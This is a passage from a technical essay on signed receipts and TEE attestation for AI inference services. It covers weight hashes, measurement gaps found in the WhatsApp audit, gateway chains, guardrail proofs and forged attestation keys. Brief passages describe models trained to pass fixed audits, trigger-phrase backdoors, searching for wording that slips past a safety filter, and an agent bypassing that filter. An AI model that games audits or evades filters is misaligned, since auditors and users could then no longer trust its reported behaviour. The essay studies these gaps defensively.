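The link between the two hashes shows where $M_q$ came from, but it doesn't show that the two models behave alike. Schnabl and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B compressed to four bits, running on a CPU, with a 16-bit version on a GPU, using 500 prompts per test. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the compressed model answered 51.4% correctly inside the TEE and the 16-bit model 58.9%. Two more runs of the compressed model without a TEE scored 52.6% and 48.6%. Scores can therefore vary by a few points between runs, but all three were below the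 16-bit model's. The team attributes the gap to precision and to differences in context length (how much text the model can take in). The compressed model gave toxic answers 2.4% of the time and the 16-bit model 2.6%, a difference too small to be meaningful at this sample size.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could audit $M_q$, deploy $M$, and use the attested link to convince others that the audit is a valid approximation. Their accuracy figures make it doubtful that the approximation is valid in general. Important audit results should come from the version that will serve users.

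### Adapters and weights that change while the server runs

A server that hashes its weights at startup puts the same hash in every receipt, even after loading an adapter, unless its code was written to update the hash. Common inference servers can load and unload adapters on request, and some can accept a whole new set of base weights without restarting.

Although an adapter is small, it can greatly change a model's behavior. Li and colleagues trained one for Qwen3-0.6B to extract hotel and restaurant bookings from dialogues. On a GPU, the model with the adapter got 62% of 400 dialogues exactly right, while the base model with three worked examples in its prompt got 14.25%. A receipt that records only the base model's hash would be the same for both.

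The simplest remedy is for the service to reject any further adapter once it has loaded one, as theirs does. The team built separate images for experiments that required switching adapters on and off. Those images have different measurements, so a verifier who has approved the fixed version would reject them.

If customers do need different adapters, the server can hash the active one and sign that hash with each response. However, the hash doesn't show whether the adapter is actually applied. When Li and colleagues loaded the real adapter with its scale $\lambda$ set to 0, the outputs matched the base model's in all 144 comparisons, and at the normal scale of 2 they differed in all 144. A customer who pays for a specialised adapter could therefore receive base-model answers with a correct adapter hash. To prevent this, the signed record has to include the scale, or the measured code has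 to set it to a fixed value.

A system can also keep checking the weights during service. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2025) describes one for models that run on phones and similar devices, where the device maker worries that a reseller will install a different model. The maker alters the weights slightly so that each layer's output carries a hidden pattern. While the model runs, a TEE on the device repeatedly picks a few layers at random, copies them into its own memory, and tests for the pattern. The system also monitors the memory pages that hold the model and stops if they change. This is meant to detect an added adapter or a replaced component.

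If an attacker has altered $t$ of a model's $L$ layers, and each of $r$ rounds tests $k$ layers, the probability that the attacker escapes detection is

$$P = \left(\binom{L-t}{k} \Big/ \binom{L}{k}\right)^{r}$$

If one of a model's 32 layers is altered and each round tests four layers at random, a single round misses the change 87.5% of the time, and 20 rounds miss it about 7% of the time. An attacker who replaces every layer fails the first round, so random checks catch a swapped model faster than a small edit.

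The design trusts the device's operating system to report changed pages. On a server, the operating system inside the CVM could do the same, since the hardware measures it at launch. The checks would then mainly protect against bugs and intruders, because an auditor must read the measured code anyway and can see whether it is able to load new weights.

### One hash, two models

Two different models can have the same weight hash if the rules for computing it leave something out, even though no one can construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. A model consists of many files, and someone has to decide which ones to hash and how to combine them.

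Tsyrulnikov's draft allows three methods of computing the weight hash. The first hashes a single weight file. The second joins all the weight files end to end, in alphabetical order by name, and hashes the result. The third hashes a manifest, which lists the hash of each file.

The second method does not record where one file ends and the next begins. Suppose a toy model computes $y = ax + b$ and stores $a$ and $b$ as text in two files. If the files contain 12 and 3, the model computes $12x + 3$. If they contain 1 and 23, it computes $x + 23$. Both pairs become 123 when joined, so the two models have the same hash. Large models mostly avoid this problem because safetensors, the usual file format, begins each file with a header that gives the name, shape and position of every block of numbers. A file cut in the wrong place would normally fail to load. A host that uses a plainer format does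 not have this protection.

A more practical gap is that the first two methods cover only the weight files, not the tokenizer or the configuration file. Suppose a large model's configuration file specifies 80 layers, and the host changes this to 60. If the inference server ignores the leftover weights, the host saves a quarter of the computation on every request. The host is now serving a different and probably much worse model with the same weight hash.

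A manifest closes both gaps if it lists all the files that matter. The draft gives the tokenizer and configuration as examples of what a manifest may include but doesn't require them, so a verifier should ask for the manifest itself. The field that names the hashing method is also optional. Without that field, a verifier can compare the hash with a known value but can't reproduce the hash from the files.

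Tinfoil's *modelwrap* (2026) shows how much detail a complete specification needs. It fixes the hash algorithm, the block sizes and the exact versions of the tools that build the image. The server never reads these settings from the disk, where the host could alter them. The image contains the configuration and tokenizer along with the weights. Modelwrap also mixes a value derived from the model's name and version into the hashes, so identical files published under another name would get a different root hash.

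One model can also have several hashes, which is common but harmless. Repacking the same weights into 15 files instead of 30 changes the hash under most schemes. A mismatch is therefore a reason for the verifier to investigate, but it does not prove that the host swapped the model.

### Identity without quality

Tsyrulnikov points out that a correct weight hash is no evidence that the model is accurate, unbiased or safe. Changing one unimportant digit in the weights changes the hash but leaves nearly every answer the same, so a different hash is no evidence of a worse model.

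This matters less with open weights, because the hospital can run any test on the copy from which it computed the reference hash. A matching hash means the test results also apply to the model that answered the pharmacist, as long as the server did not compress or adapt the weights after hashing them.

If the weights are secret, the hospital has only a 32-byte hash. If the hash is the same in March and September, the host used the same files in both months, which helps a customer who suspects that the model has quietly become worse. Two customers can also compare receipts to see whether they got the same model. But the hashes would also match if the host had served a small model under the large model's name from the first day. Tinfoil offers private models on this basis. The owner can encrypt the disk image and release the key only to an attested server, and users can confirm that the model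 has not changed without seeing it.

### Linking a secret hash to a test result

*Attestable Audit*, a paper by Takuma Imamura for a workshop at the end of October 2026, proposes a way to learn more about a secret model. (A different paper from 2025 has nearly the same title.) Imamura starts from the premise that users who cannot inspect a program or file have to trust whoever supplied its reference value, and wants to replace that trust with a test that runs inside a TEE.

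For a language model, the developer gives the secret weights to an auditing program in a CVM with a confidential GPU. The program hashes the weights and scores the model on a benchmark, such as one that measures how well it resists malicious instructions hidden in its input. The TEE then issues an attestation report that covers the weight hash, the test settings and the score. Later, an open-source inference server in another CVM attests to the hash of the weights it has loaded, and the user confirms that the two reports contain the same hash. The user can then conclude, without seeing the weights, that the model behind the server got that score.

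The argument works only if the user can inspect both the auditing program and the inference server. If the auditing program were secret too, the user would be trusting its author instead of the model's developer. Imamura also recommends that a neutral party host the audit, because someone with physical access to the machine and a reason to cheat might be able to extract its keys.

His prototype runs a security scanner over Python scripts inside Intel SGX and produces a signed report on the result, but it does not test weights. The best evidence that the idea works for language models is a 2025 prototype by Schnabl and colleagues, which ran benchmarks on Llama-3.1-8B. Their protocol attaches the audit result to each attested response.

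A genuine certificate can still mislead. Imamura notes that a developer can run many audits and show only the good ones, so users should say in advance which test and settings they require. Schnabl and colleagues have the TEE publish results in a public log. This would help, but the host controls the network and could block an unwelcome result before it reached the log.

A harder problem is that a model can be built to pass an audit. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) studied audits based on zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a statement about secret data without revealing the data. Many of these audits prove how a model performed on one fixed set of test questions. The team manipulated the training data to produce a model that did score over 99% on the audit set, and the scheme certified this with a valid proof,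 but the model scored under 30% on fresh questions from the same distribution.

Their attacks target zero-knowledge schemes but exploit the choice of test, not the cryptography. I therefore see no reason why a hardware-based audit with a fixed, known test would resist them better.

A developer who knows the questions before training can prepare for them, whether a proof or a TEE certifies the score. Imamura's scheme makes the audit settings public. Schnabl and colleagues encrypt the test data so that only the TEE can read it, partly to prevent this, but somebody can still leak the test, or the developer can work it out from repeated attempts.

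The weight hash can help here if the developer publishes it before the auditor draws new questions. The hash fixes the model, so the developer cannot train on those questions without changing the hash. Even 20 fresh questions would expose the model that Luck and colleagues built, since it would get about six right.

Fresh questions test only the kinds of input the auditor thought to sample. A model trained to misbehave when it sees a particular phrase would pass unless that phrase came up. The benchmark also runs under the auditor's settings, so its score may not hold if the host serves the same weights with a different system prompt.

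## Settings and servers that also shape the answer

Two hosts can load the same weight files, pass every weight-hash check, and still give different answers to the same question. The weights turn text into a score for each possible next word. The host's software determines what text the model receives, how words are chosen from the scores, and what happens to those words before the user sees them.

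Suppose that after "These two drugs" the model gives "interact" a score of 2 and "are" a score of 1. The server converts the scores $z_i$ into probabilities using the temperature $T$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If these are the only two candidates and $T = 1$, the server picks "interact" 73% of the time and "are" 27% of the time, and "are" may well continue "safe to take together". At $T = 0.2$, it picks "interact" more than 99% of the time. At $T = 1$, the pharmacist's answer can depend on the random seed, the number that starts the server's random number generator.

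### What else decides the answer

The table lists the main settings, with an example of how each could change an answer. The last column shows what the three receipt designs described earlier record about each setting.

| Setting | Example | What receipts record today |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | "Answer in one sentence" removes a warning about kidney disease | *Trusted Model Environment* signs a hash of it; the others cover it only if the user sends it |
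| Chat template, which wraps each message in the markers the model was trained on | Without the marker that opens the model's turn, the model continues the pharmacist's message instead of answering | Nothing |
| Sampling settings | At a higher temperature, the model more often picks an unlikely word | Only values the user sends |
| Random seed | The same question gets "yes" in the morning and "no" in the afternoon | Only a value the user sends |
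| Precision | A four-bit copy picks a different word when two scores are nearly equal | Nothing, if the server compresses after hashing |
| Context truncation | A server with an 8,000-token limit drops the first third of a 12,000-token patient history, including the blood thinner | Nothing |
| Retrieved documents | The server adds an outdated leaflet to the prompt, and the model repeats its advice | Only documents the user's own software sends |
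| Tools | With the dose calculator switched off, the model guesses the dose | Only the tools the user lists in the request |
| Output filters | A filter replaces an answer about overdoses with a refusal | *Trusted Model Environment* signs its leak check; Phala's hashes show whether the gateway changed the answer |
| Engine options | A small model drafts words for the large one to check, and a loose acceptance rule lets poor drafts through | Nothing |

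A receipt that covers a value the user sent shows only that the server received that value. The server could ignore a requested temperature of 0 and the request hash would still match. If the user sends no temperature, the server applies its own default, which none of the three designs records.

The request hash fails to capture the chat template and truncation for a different reason. Tsyrulnikov notes that the server computes this hash using its own definition of the request, and that the model may read different bytes after the server's processing. In the truncation example, the receipt would contain the correct hash of all 12,000 tokens, although the model read only 8,000.

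His draft leaves two groups of additions to a possible later profile, for which it gives no date. The first contains the temperature, two limits on how many candidate words the server considers (top-p and top-k), the seed, and the stop sequences that end an answer. The second would split the request hash into separate hashes for the user's input, the system prompt, the retrieved documents, and a log of tool calls and their results. It could also include a hash of the previous receipt to link the turns of a conversation. The draft does not list the chat template, truncation, output filters, compression, or drafting by a small model among the possible additions.

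If the temperature were signed, the hospital could reject any receipt with a value other than 0, which Tsyrulnikov calls policy-pinning. An auditor would still have to confirm from the measured code that the server applied the signed temperature.

The host can also fix a setting in the measured software image, so the receipt needs no field for it. This works well for the chat template and the engine options, which a host rarely changes, but badly for anything that varies between requests, because each change produces new measurements.

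### When the measurement leaves something out

Fixing settings this way works only if the measurement covers them. A measurement is complete for a claim if the host cannot change anything the claim depends on without changing the measurement. A CVM gets data from its host at startup, including disks, network settings, a description of the hardware, and environment variables (named values that programs read when they start). The host could truncate the patient history by changing a single variable that sets the maximum context length. If the measurement doesn't cover that variable, the attestation report is the same whether the limit is 8,000 tokens or 128,000.

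An audit of WhatsApp's private AI service gives the best public examples of incomplete measurement. The service runs language models in CVMs on AMD processors with NVIDIA H100 GPUs to summarise users' messages without letting Meta read them. Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to review it before launch. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports 28 issues, eight of them of high severity, found in 12 engineer-weeks. The auditors mainly looked for ways to leak messages, but most of what they found about measurements applies equally to receipts.

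#### An environment file that could load code

When a WhatsApp CVM started, it read a disk image that the host supplied. One file on that disk set environment variables for a startup program, and the startup script copied every file ending in .json from a certain folder. On Linux, the environment variable LD_PRELOAD makes a program load an extra library before anything else. A Meta engineer with access to the host could therefore put a malicious library on the disk, give it a name ending in .json, and add one line to the file of environment variables to load it.

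The library would have run with full privileges inside the CVM. No measurement covered the disk image, so attestation would still have succeeded. In a server that signs receipts, such a library could rewrite answers before the server hashed them, and the receipts would pass every check.

According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), Meta's fix restricts these variables to letters, digits and a few symbols, and checks for dangerous names such as LD_PRELOAD. That is reasonable for a service that mainly promises secrecy. It would not be enough for input-output attestation, because a value such as "8000" contains only digits and can still change the answer. For receipts, the server has to measure or record every variable that affects the output, even those that could never leak a message.

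#### Hardware tables that could write to memory

The host also gives each virtual machine a set of ACPI tables, which describe its hardware to the operating system. These tables can contain small programs that the operating system runs while it starts. The auditors wrote a table for a fake device, with a program that stored a recognisable value at a chosen address in the CVM's memory. They started the machine and found the value there. The AMD chip does not measure these tables at launch, so the measurement did not change.

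An attacker could use the same method to read or alter other data in protected memory. Meta replaced the bootloader (the program that starts the operating system) with one that verifies the tables. According to Trail of Bits, tampering with them now changes the measurement.

#### Prompts that could swap places

NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), a separate assessment of WhatsApp's service, describes a public log, run by Cloudflare, that holds hashes of the service's system prompts and TEE software. Only reviewers under a confidentiality agreement can see the prompts themselves.

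The hashing method was flawed because it left out file names. The system hashed the contents of each file in a folder, sorted those hashes by file name, and hashed the result. Hess and colleagues give the example of a folder with one prompt for summarising long conversations and another for short ones. An engineer could rename the first file "ignored.json" and give the second file the first one's old name. The contents stay in the same order, so the hash doesn't change, but the service now summarises long conversations with the prompt meant for short ones.

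The auditors also combined this flaw with the servers' practice of loading model weights from pickle files, a Python format that can contain executable code. An engineer could include an extra file that nobody reviews closely because nothing seems to use it, and later rename it so that the server loads it as weights. Meta fixed the pickle problem. The audit's detailed findings list the missing file names as unresolved, although its executive summary counts them as resolved. The auditors suggest packing each folder into a single archive that preserves the names, which would fix the flaw with little overhead.

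#### A measured program that checks too little

A measurement often covers one program directly and relies on that program to check the next. At the time of the audit, an engineer compiled WhatsApp's bootloader by hand and stored the result where other developers could replace it. The auditors describe how a developer could substitute a version that compares only the first four bytes of a hash instead of all 32. It would behave identically in ordinary testing, so Meta would approve and publish the new measurement.

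The developer can then generate modified startup files until one has a hash with the right first four bytes. This takes about $2^{32}$ (4.3 billion) attempts, which an ordinary computer can manage. Matching all 32 bytes would take about $2^{256}$ attempts. The CVM would start the modified files under an approved measurement. Meta has since automated its builds and now logs where each program came from. When the audit appeared, however, outsiders still could not rebuild the whole image from public source code, and the auditors rate the issue as partially resolved.

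An auditor of an inference server should list everything the host can supply, find the code that measures or restricts each item, and test with hostile values. Trail of Bits believes such testing could have caught many of WhatsApp's problems.

### From the user to the GPU

A complete measurement still describes only one machine. A request may pass through a reseller, a gateway and a provider's own gateway before it reaches the inference server and its GPUs. Each server on the route can change the request or the answer, and can control where the request goes next.

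Phala's receipts contain only the gateway's own record of its check on the next server. On Phala's endpoint for confidential models, the gateway at least blocks a request if that check fails.

Xie and colleagues built a gateway that is simpler to audit, because the 851 lines of code in its trusted path pass requests and answers through without converting them. Its attestation supports the claim that nobody at the gateway changed the text. But the untrusted host still chooses which provider account serves a request, and the design assumes that the provider is honest. If a smaller model than expected answered the request, the gateway would still deliver its answer unchanged.

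WhatsApp's service also checks its servers in stages. The phone checks a CVM called the orchestrator, which checks the CVM that runs the summarising model and another that runs an output filter. Hess and colleagues found that the orchestrator did not confirm which type of server it had reached. The host could redirect a request meant for the output filter to the summarising server, and the attestation would pass because both servers were genuine. Meta fixed this. The auditors also found that the servers running the models did not verify the GPUs' attestation reports, and recommended another review once Meta finished building that part. A user's phone could not have detected either problem because it received evidence only about the orchestrator.

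#### What NanoGPT documents

NanoGPT, which resells access to many companies' models, publishes a detailed account of these gaps. Its November 2026 documentation covers models it serves through RedPill, a gateway whose receipts contain the same events as Phala's. RedPill sends requests on to other providers. On 12 November, it sent requests for two models to Tinfoil, one to NEAR AI and two to Chutes. It can change these routes.

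The evidence in the session document that RedPill's receipt points to depends on the provider:

| Provider behind RedPill | Evidence in the session | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tinfoil | GPU attestation marked "unknown" | Any hardware evidence |
| 0G | GPU attestation marked "unknown" | Evidence about the GPU |
| NEAR AI | Evidence about NEAR AI's own gateway; GPU attestation marked "unknown" | Evidence about the machine that runs the model |
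| Chutes | Evidence about the particular server that replied | A hardware guarantee for the encryption key, which comes from Chutes' own list of servers |

A missing item doesn't mean the provider has no protection. Tinfoil measures its model files at launch, and its own client can check its servers directly, but this evidence doesn't reach a customer who gets a Tinfoil-hosted model through two intermediaries. For NEAR AI, the customer has attestation for two successive gateways but none for the computer that generated the answer.

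When Chutes or Tinfoil answers NanoGPT directly, without going through RedPill, the reply has no signed receipt. The customer can check only the provider's attestation report and a header that names the provider, which are evidence about the service, not about that particular reply.

NanoGPT also alters the text. It adapts each request before forwarding it, so the request hash in RedPill's receipt covers NanoGPT's version and not the customer's. It normally rebuilds replies that arrive in one piece, and may repair tool calls, filter out the model's reasoning or retry an empty answer. A customer can use a special header to get the exact bytes RedPill signed, without those repairs. This option does not exist for Gemma 4 31B, whose replies NanoGPT always rewrites, or for any reply from Chutes. In NanoGPT's tests, receipts disappeared from RedPill within a day, so customers should save them immediately.

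NanoGPT withholds a route until its TEE measurements have been independently verified. As of 19 November, this affected eight listings, including GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V3.2. Requests for them return an error, and NanoGPT calls the restriction temporary. Withholding unverified routes is the right policy, but customers who rely on attested access to one model need a plan for when it has no verified route.

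A customer who cares about the GPU should reject any session that marks GPU attestation as "unknown", even if the receipt's signature is valid. The hospital could also refuse to use intermediaries, which would leave it with fewer parties to check but also fewer models to choose from.

### Proving that a safety filter ran

Researchers have built a dedicated proof for one of these settings, the output filter. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who offers an AI agent online and claims that a safety filter, or guardrail, checks its responses. The developer does not want to reveal how the agent works, so users cannot see whether the filter is there.

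Their solution puts an open-source program in a TEE. This program contains the filter $g$ and controls everything that goes into and comes out of the agent. The hardware measures the program, and only then does the program load the developer's private agent $A$. For each request $x$, it produces

$$r = g(x, A), \qquad d = \mathrm{Hash}(x, r)$$

and the hardware signs an attestation report that contains both the measurement and $d$. The user checks the report in the usual way and recomputes $d$ from the request and the response. If everything matches, the response came from a run that included that filter. The report does not identify the agent, which can have any system prompt and call any model.

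The team tested three forms of cheating on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They changed a line of the filter's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the report in 100, and the text of the response in another 100. Verification caught all 210 attempts.

Running the filter and generating responses took 25 to 38% longer inside the TEE. One filter, Llama Guard 3, took 547 milliseconds instead of 421. Producing the attestation added about 98 milliseconds, and a user can verify it in about 5. The team reports an average overhead of 34%. From their figures, the full process took about 41% longer with Llama Guard and 28% longer with Loki, a fact-checking filter that searches the web and takes 16 seconds even without a TEE. Individual times varied widely, so these percentages are rough. The TEE also needed a larger machine, at $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, which is still a small expense for a business.

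Jin and colleagues warn against treating the proof as evidence that a response is safe. In their tests, Llama Guard caught 54% of unsafe examples, and 41% of the examples it flagged were safe. The 46% of unsafe examples it missed would have gone through with a valid proof. Because the filter is open source, a dishonest developer can also run a copy privately and search for wording that gets past it. The team's example is a financial news agent that gives users false advice and attaches a genuine proof to it.

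They also point out that the agent runs inside the same TEE as the filter, so an agent that can execute commands there may be able to bypass the filter or interfere with it. They suggest allowing the developer to supply only prompts, not code. This would remove a serious risk but exclude agents whose value comes from custom code.

In the experiments, the agent used GPT-5.1 through an external service, and the filter's model, Llama Guard, also ran on someone else's servers. The attestation therefore covers the code that called Llama Guard but provides no evidence about which model replied. Jin and colleagues leave it to the user to decide whether to trust those services. A stronger version would run Llama Guard inside the TEE and include a hash of its weights in the attestation report.

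### What each field supports

The claims in the middle column depend on the verifier having checked the signing key against the attestation report and accepted the measured software. Most fields come from Tsyrulnikov's draft, and the last three rows from the other designs.

| Field | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Request hash | The server received exactly these bytes | The model read all of them, and nothing else |
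| Response hash | The server signed exactly these bytes as its response | The model wrote them without a filter or another program changing them |
| Weight hash | The server read model files with this hash | The model ran at full precision, without an adapter, or performs well |
| Measurements | The TEE started this software | Every setting that affects the answer is in the measurement |
| Hash of the attestation report | The receipt belongs with this particular report | The GPU was in confidential mode |
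| Model name, version and policy version | The server's software wrote these labels | The labels are accurate |
| Time | The server's clock showed this time | The exchange took place then |
| Hash of the system prompt, in *Trusted Model Environment* | The server used the prompt that has this hash | The temperature and other sampling settings were the expected ones |
| Gateway's check of the next server, in Phala's receipt | The gateway recorded that the server passed | A particular model answered on a protected GPU |
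| Hash of request and response, in Jin and colleagues' attestation | The response came from a run that included the filter | The response is safe, or a particular model wrote it |

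## How a valid signature can support a false claim

When the host returns a receipt with the pharmacist's answer, it makes a per-response claim: the 70-billion-parameter model with this weight hash, running on server software with these measurements, produced this answer to this request. The signature shows only that somebody with the private key signed the record. To get from the signature to the claim, the hospital has to assume six more things:

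1. The chip keeps the host out of the TEE.
2. Attestation keys stay secret, and the vendor certifies only keys that belong to genuine chips.
3. The measurements match the software that started.
4. The software does what its source code says, and somebody competent has read that source.
5. Nobody has altered the software or taken its signing key since launch.
6. The GPU that did the arithmetic belongs to this TEE and is in confidential mode.

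Tsyrulnikov lists four assumptions in his draft: a correct chip, a verifiable chain of vendor certificates, honest server software, and a signing key bound to that software. If one fails, he considers the guarantees that depend on it void. A host that wants to cheat needs to break only one of them, and can choose the easiest. The GPU isn't on his list because his receipts don't cover it.

### Which fields the hardware backs

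A receipt that follows Tsyrulnikov's draft has 18 fields. A verifier can tie only the measurements and the hash of the attestation report to the hardware, and the server software writes those too. Tsyrulnikov calls it a misrepresentation to present the measurements as verified before comparing them with the report.

The hospital can recompute the request and response hashes to confirm the bytes, but a match doesn't prove that the response is the model's output for that request. Suppose a caching bug makes the server return an answer it wrote for another patient's medication list. The server hashes the pharmacist's request and the wrong answer, then signs both. Both hashes match what the hospital sent and received, but the claim that the model produced this answer for this request is false, even though nobody cheated.

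A dishonest server has to falsify very few fields. It could load a small model, copy the large model's public weight hash into the receipt, and fill in the request and response hashes truthfully. The receipt's fields for peak memory and running time could reveal the swap, since a small model uses less memory and answers faster, but the same software writes those numbers and can falsify them too.

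A receipt can also be accurate and leave out something the customer is paying for. Zhou and colleagues define the integrity of a model service by two conditions. Let $M^*$ be the model the customer contracted for and $S$ the system that actually answers. For every request $x$ in the customer's workload,

$$D\big(S(x), M^*(x)\big) \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad c(S, x) = \pi\big(\tau_S(x)\big)$$

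The first condition keeps the distance $D$ between the two distributions of answers within a tolerance $\epsilon$. The second requires the charge $c$ to equal the published price $\pi$ for the tokens used, $\tau_S(x)$. The weight hash is relevant to the first, but none of the 18 fields contains a token count, so a host that runs the right model can still overcharge while issuing valid receipts.

### If the chip leaks

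TEEs have leaked protected data before. Gloria Z cites the attacks Foreshadow, which let other software on the same machine read protected memory, and Plundervolt, which caused computing errors that exposed keys. Vendors can patch flaws like these, but she expects more because the designs are complex and largely closed to outside researchers.

The effect on receipts depends on what leaks. If the host can read prompts, patients lose their privacy, but the receipts are still true. If the host can read the key that signs receipts, it can sign any record, including a false one, and the hospital's checks would all pass because the attestation report contains the matching public key.

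Vendors do not treat every leak as a flaw. *TDXRay*, a research project, traced which parts of memory a TDX virtual machine used, working entirely from the host. AMD's reply, also titled *TDXRay*, classes the techniques as known, documented and outside SEV-SNP's threat model, the list of attacks the product is meant to withstand. AMD advises developers to write constant-time code, whose timing and memory accesses do not depend on secrets. An auditor should therefore check that the code that signs receipts is written this way.

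### If somebody obtains an attestation key

An attestation key is more useful to a cheat than a receipt key, because whoever holds it can sign false reports about any software. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) obtained attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date.

In the hospital's case, the host could sign a report that lists exactly the measurements the hospital expects and contains a public key that the host generated itself. An unprotected server could then answer the questions while the host signed the receipts. All the hospital's checks would pass, but the receipts would give it no more assurance than an unsupported statement from the host.

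Checking the firmware version does not help. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes how researchers forged a report with nonsensical measurements that still verified at Intel's highest trust level. A verifier that compares measurements with the expected values would reject that report, but the forger could just as easily have used those values.

The attack requires physical access to a machine, and Chuang and colleagues put it within a hobbyist's budget. Both chip makers regard it as outside what their products promise:

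- Intel responded to two earlier physical attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, by acknowledging that they can reach attestation keys. It considers them outside the scope of its memory encryption and does not plan to issue a CVE (an entry in the public register of security flaws). Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves that position unchanged.
- AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigations, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

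Intel suggests using a memory-integrity mode on its newer server chips as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. But Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no microcode update can change the memory encryption in current processors. They expect physical attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

### When the host is the suspect

The vendors' position makes sense for a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider and mainly fears hackers or a curious administrator. The provider guards the building, and the TEE protects against software attacks. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes TEEs as separating who runs the chip from who secures it and who controls the data. Without protection against physical access, that separation depends on whoever runs the chip behaving well.

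With input-output attestation, the suspect is the host. Hardware vendors exclude physical attacks from their threat models, but if the host owns the machine, only the host and its staff are well placed to carry out those attacks. Chuang and colleagues point to the same mismatch in other deployments, where applications use TEEs specifically to avoid trusting the operator, although the hardware relies on the operator for physical security.

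How much this matters depends on who holds the machine. Suppose the hospital's host is a small reseller that rents virtual machines from a major cloud provider. The reseller can't physically access the provider's machines, but it could buy its own server, obtain that server's key, and use it to sign reports. A verifier that accepts any genuine Intel chip would accept those reports. To prevent this, the verifier can accept only chips in known places. Intel notes that platform owners can show which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain services have begun to verify location or keep lists of approved processors. With such a list, the hospital would reject a report from a chip in the reseller's office.

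If the host runs its own data centre, a list of approved processors gives much less protection, because the host can attack a machine on the list. Security cameras and locked cages deter a dishonest employee, as Gloria Z points out, but not the company that installed them. An outside party would have to control access to the machines, or an inspector would need evidence that doesn't depend on the chip, such as recomputing the response on trusted equipment.

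The second assumption also covers the vendor. Gloria Z suggests spreading trust over keys from several parties, or deriving a chip's identity from tiny physical variations in its silicon. Open projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra let outsiders inspect the design of security components, but not what a factory puts in the package. These measures don't help the hospital with the machines its host has today.

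### From the measurement to the source code

If the chip and its keys are sound, a matching measurement identifies a program, but the measurement may be incomplete. WhatsApp's measurements, for example, omitted some files and variables. In such a case, the receipt still identifies the measured components, but the host can change the rest.

Next, the hospital has to know what the identified program does. Xie and colleagues propose a four-step procedure called ARPA, for audit, reproduce, pin and attest. The user, or a coding agent working for the user, reads the source code and builds it to obtain the measurement. The user's software stores that value and sends nothing to a server whose attestation report shows a different one. The procedure does not need a central auditor.

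To test whether ordinary users could do the audit step, Xie and colleagues planted ten violations of the security rules in their gateway's code and asked two commercially available coding agents to find them. One found eight and the other found all ten. This is encouraging, but the trial was small, the team designed the flaws itself, and the gateway was deliberately small. An inference server is far larger and runs on top of an operating system and GPU drivers.

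Even a good detection rate leaves room for a cheat. If an auditor catches each flaw with a probability of 80%, independently of the others, the chance of catching all of five flaws is

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

If a host hides five ways to falsify the weight hash, at least one would go undetected about two thirds of the time. Simplifying the code helps more than slightly improving the auditor. Gloria Z recommends an image that contains only the operating system's kernel, its startup program and the application, with no shell or package manager that somebody could use to change the system later.

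Two honest builds of the same source code often produce different files because the files include details of the machine that compiled them. An auditor who gets a hash that doesn't match therefore can't tell a harmless difference from tampering. In a reproducible build, the developer fixes every input, including the compiler, system libraries and build scripts, so anyone can produce an identical file. Gloria Z notes that reproducible builds are still not the norm. A common substitute is a trusted build service such as GitHub Actions, which signs a statement that it built a certain file from certain source code, but the hospital then also has to trust GitHub.

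If the source is secret, the hospital has to trust whoever was allowed to read it. If that trust is misplaced, the receipts are still useful as long as the first three assumptions hold, because they identify the exact program that made each claim. If an inspector later obtains the source code and finds that the program falsifies weight hashes, every receipt with that program's measurement becomes evidence against the host.

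Xie and colleagues also include the user's verifier in the code that must be correct. If a hospital's verifier accepts any measurement when its list of approved values fails to load, even a flawless server does not protect the hospital.

### Changes after launch

The launch measurements describe what started, but a server may run for months afterwards. Gloria Z warns that an operating system kernel compromised after startup could modify programs, replace shared libraries or alter configuration files. The launch report would stay the same and the server would keep its signing key, so its receipts would look exactly like those from before the attack.

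An intruder who copies the signing key can also use it elsewhere. The damage then depends on when the verifier asks for a new report. Suppose the host restarts the hospital's server after a break-in. The server generates a new key, and in the TDX construction described earlier, the hospital's next session begins with a report that covers the new key and a new nonce. That report doesn't cover the stolen key, so the intruder can't use that key in the new session. But the intruder can still sign receipts dated before the restart and attach the old report, which is genuine. The hospital can compare these receipts with its own records, but an inspector who didn't take part in the exchange has none and would accept the forgeries.

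Restarting servers often and asking for a new report each time limits how long a stolen key is useful in live sessions, but it does not protect old records.

### Old evidence presented as new

Tsyrulnikov separates freshness from recentness. A receipt is fresh if it contains a nonce that the verifier has just chosen. If the verifier checks only the time, the receipt is at best recent, and even that depends on the clock being right. On Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, the TEE takes its time from the host, so a host could set the clock back and get a receipt dated last month from software that is working correctly.

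A compromised server can also sign receipts in advance. Suppose an auditor sends the same test question every Monday and checks only the time on the receipt. The host could prepare a month of correctly dated receipts for that question, with good answers from the large model, and then switch to a smaller model for everybody else. The auditor could prevent this by choosing a new nonce each Monday. Tsyrulnikov requires a verifier to use either its own nonce or a list of identifiers it has already seen if it is going to claim that a response came from a TEE. Only the nonce would help in this example, because the auditor would never have seen the identifiers on the prepared receipts.

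The host can also run old software. Last year's release of the inference server may contain a bug that mislabels adapters, but the host can still start it, and its measurements will be genuine. Tsyrulnikov recommends keeping lists of accepted and rejected measurements and firmware versions. The hospital has to remove the old release from its accepted list, because the attestation report won't show that a newer one exists.

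### Whether the GPU belongs to this TEE

The sixth assumption fails if the CPU side is genuine but the arithmetic runs on an unprotected GPU. The receipt still identifies the server software and the model files, but the host could read the prompts and weights on the GPU and interfere with the computation without changing the weight hash.

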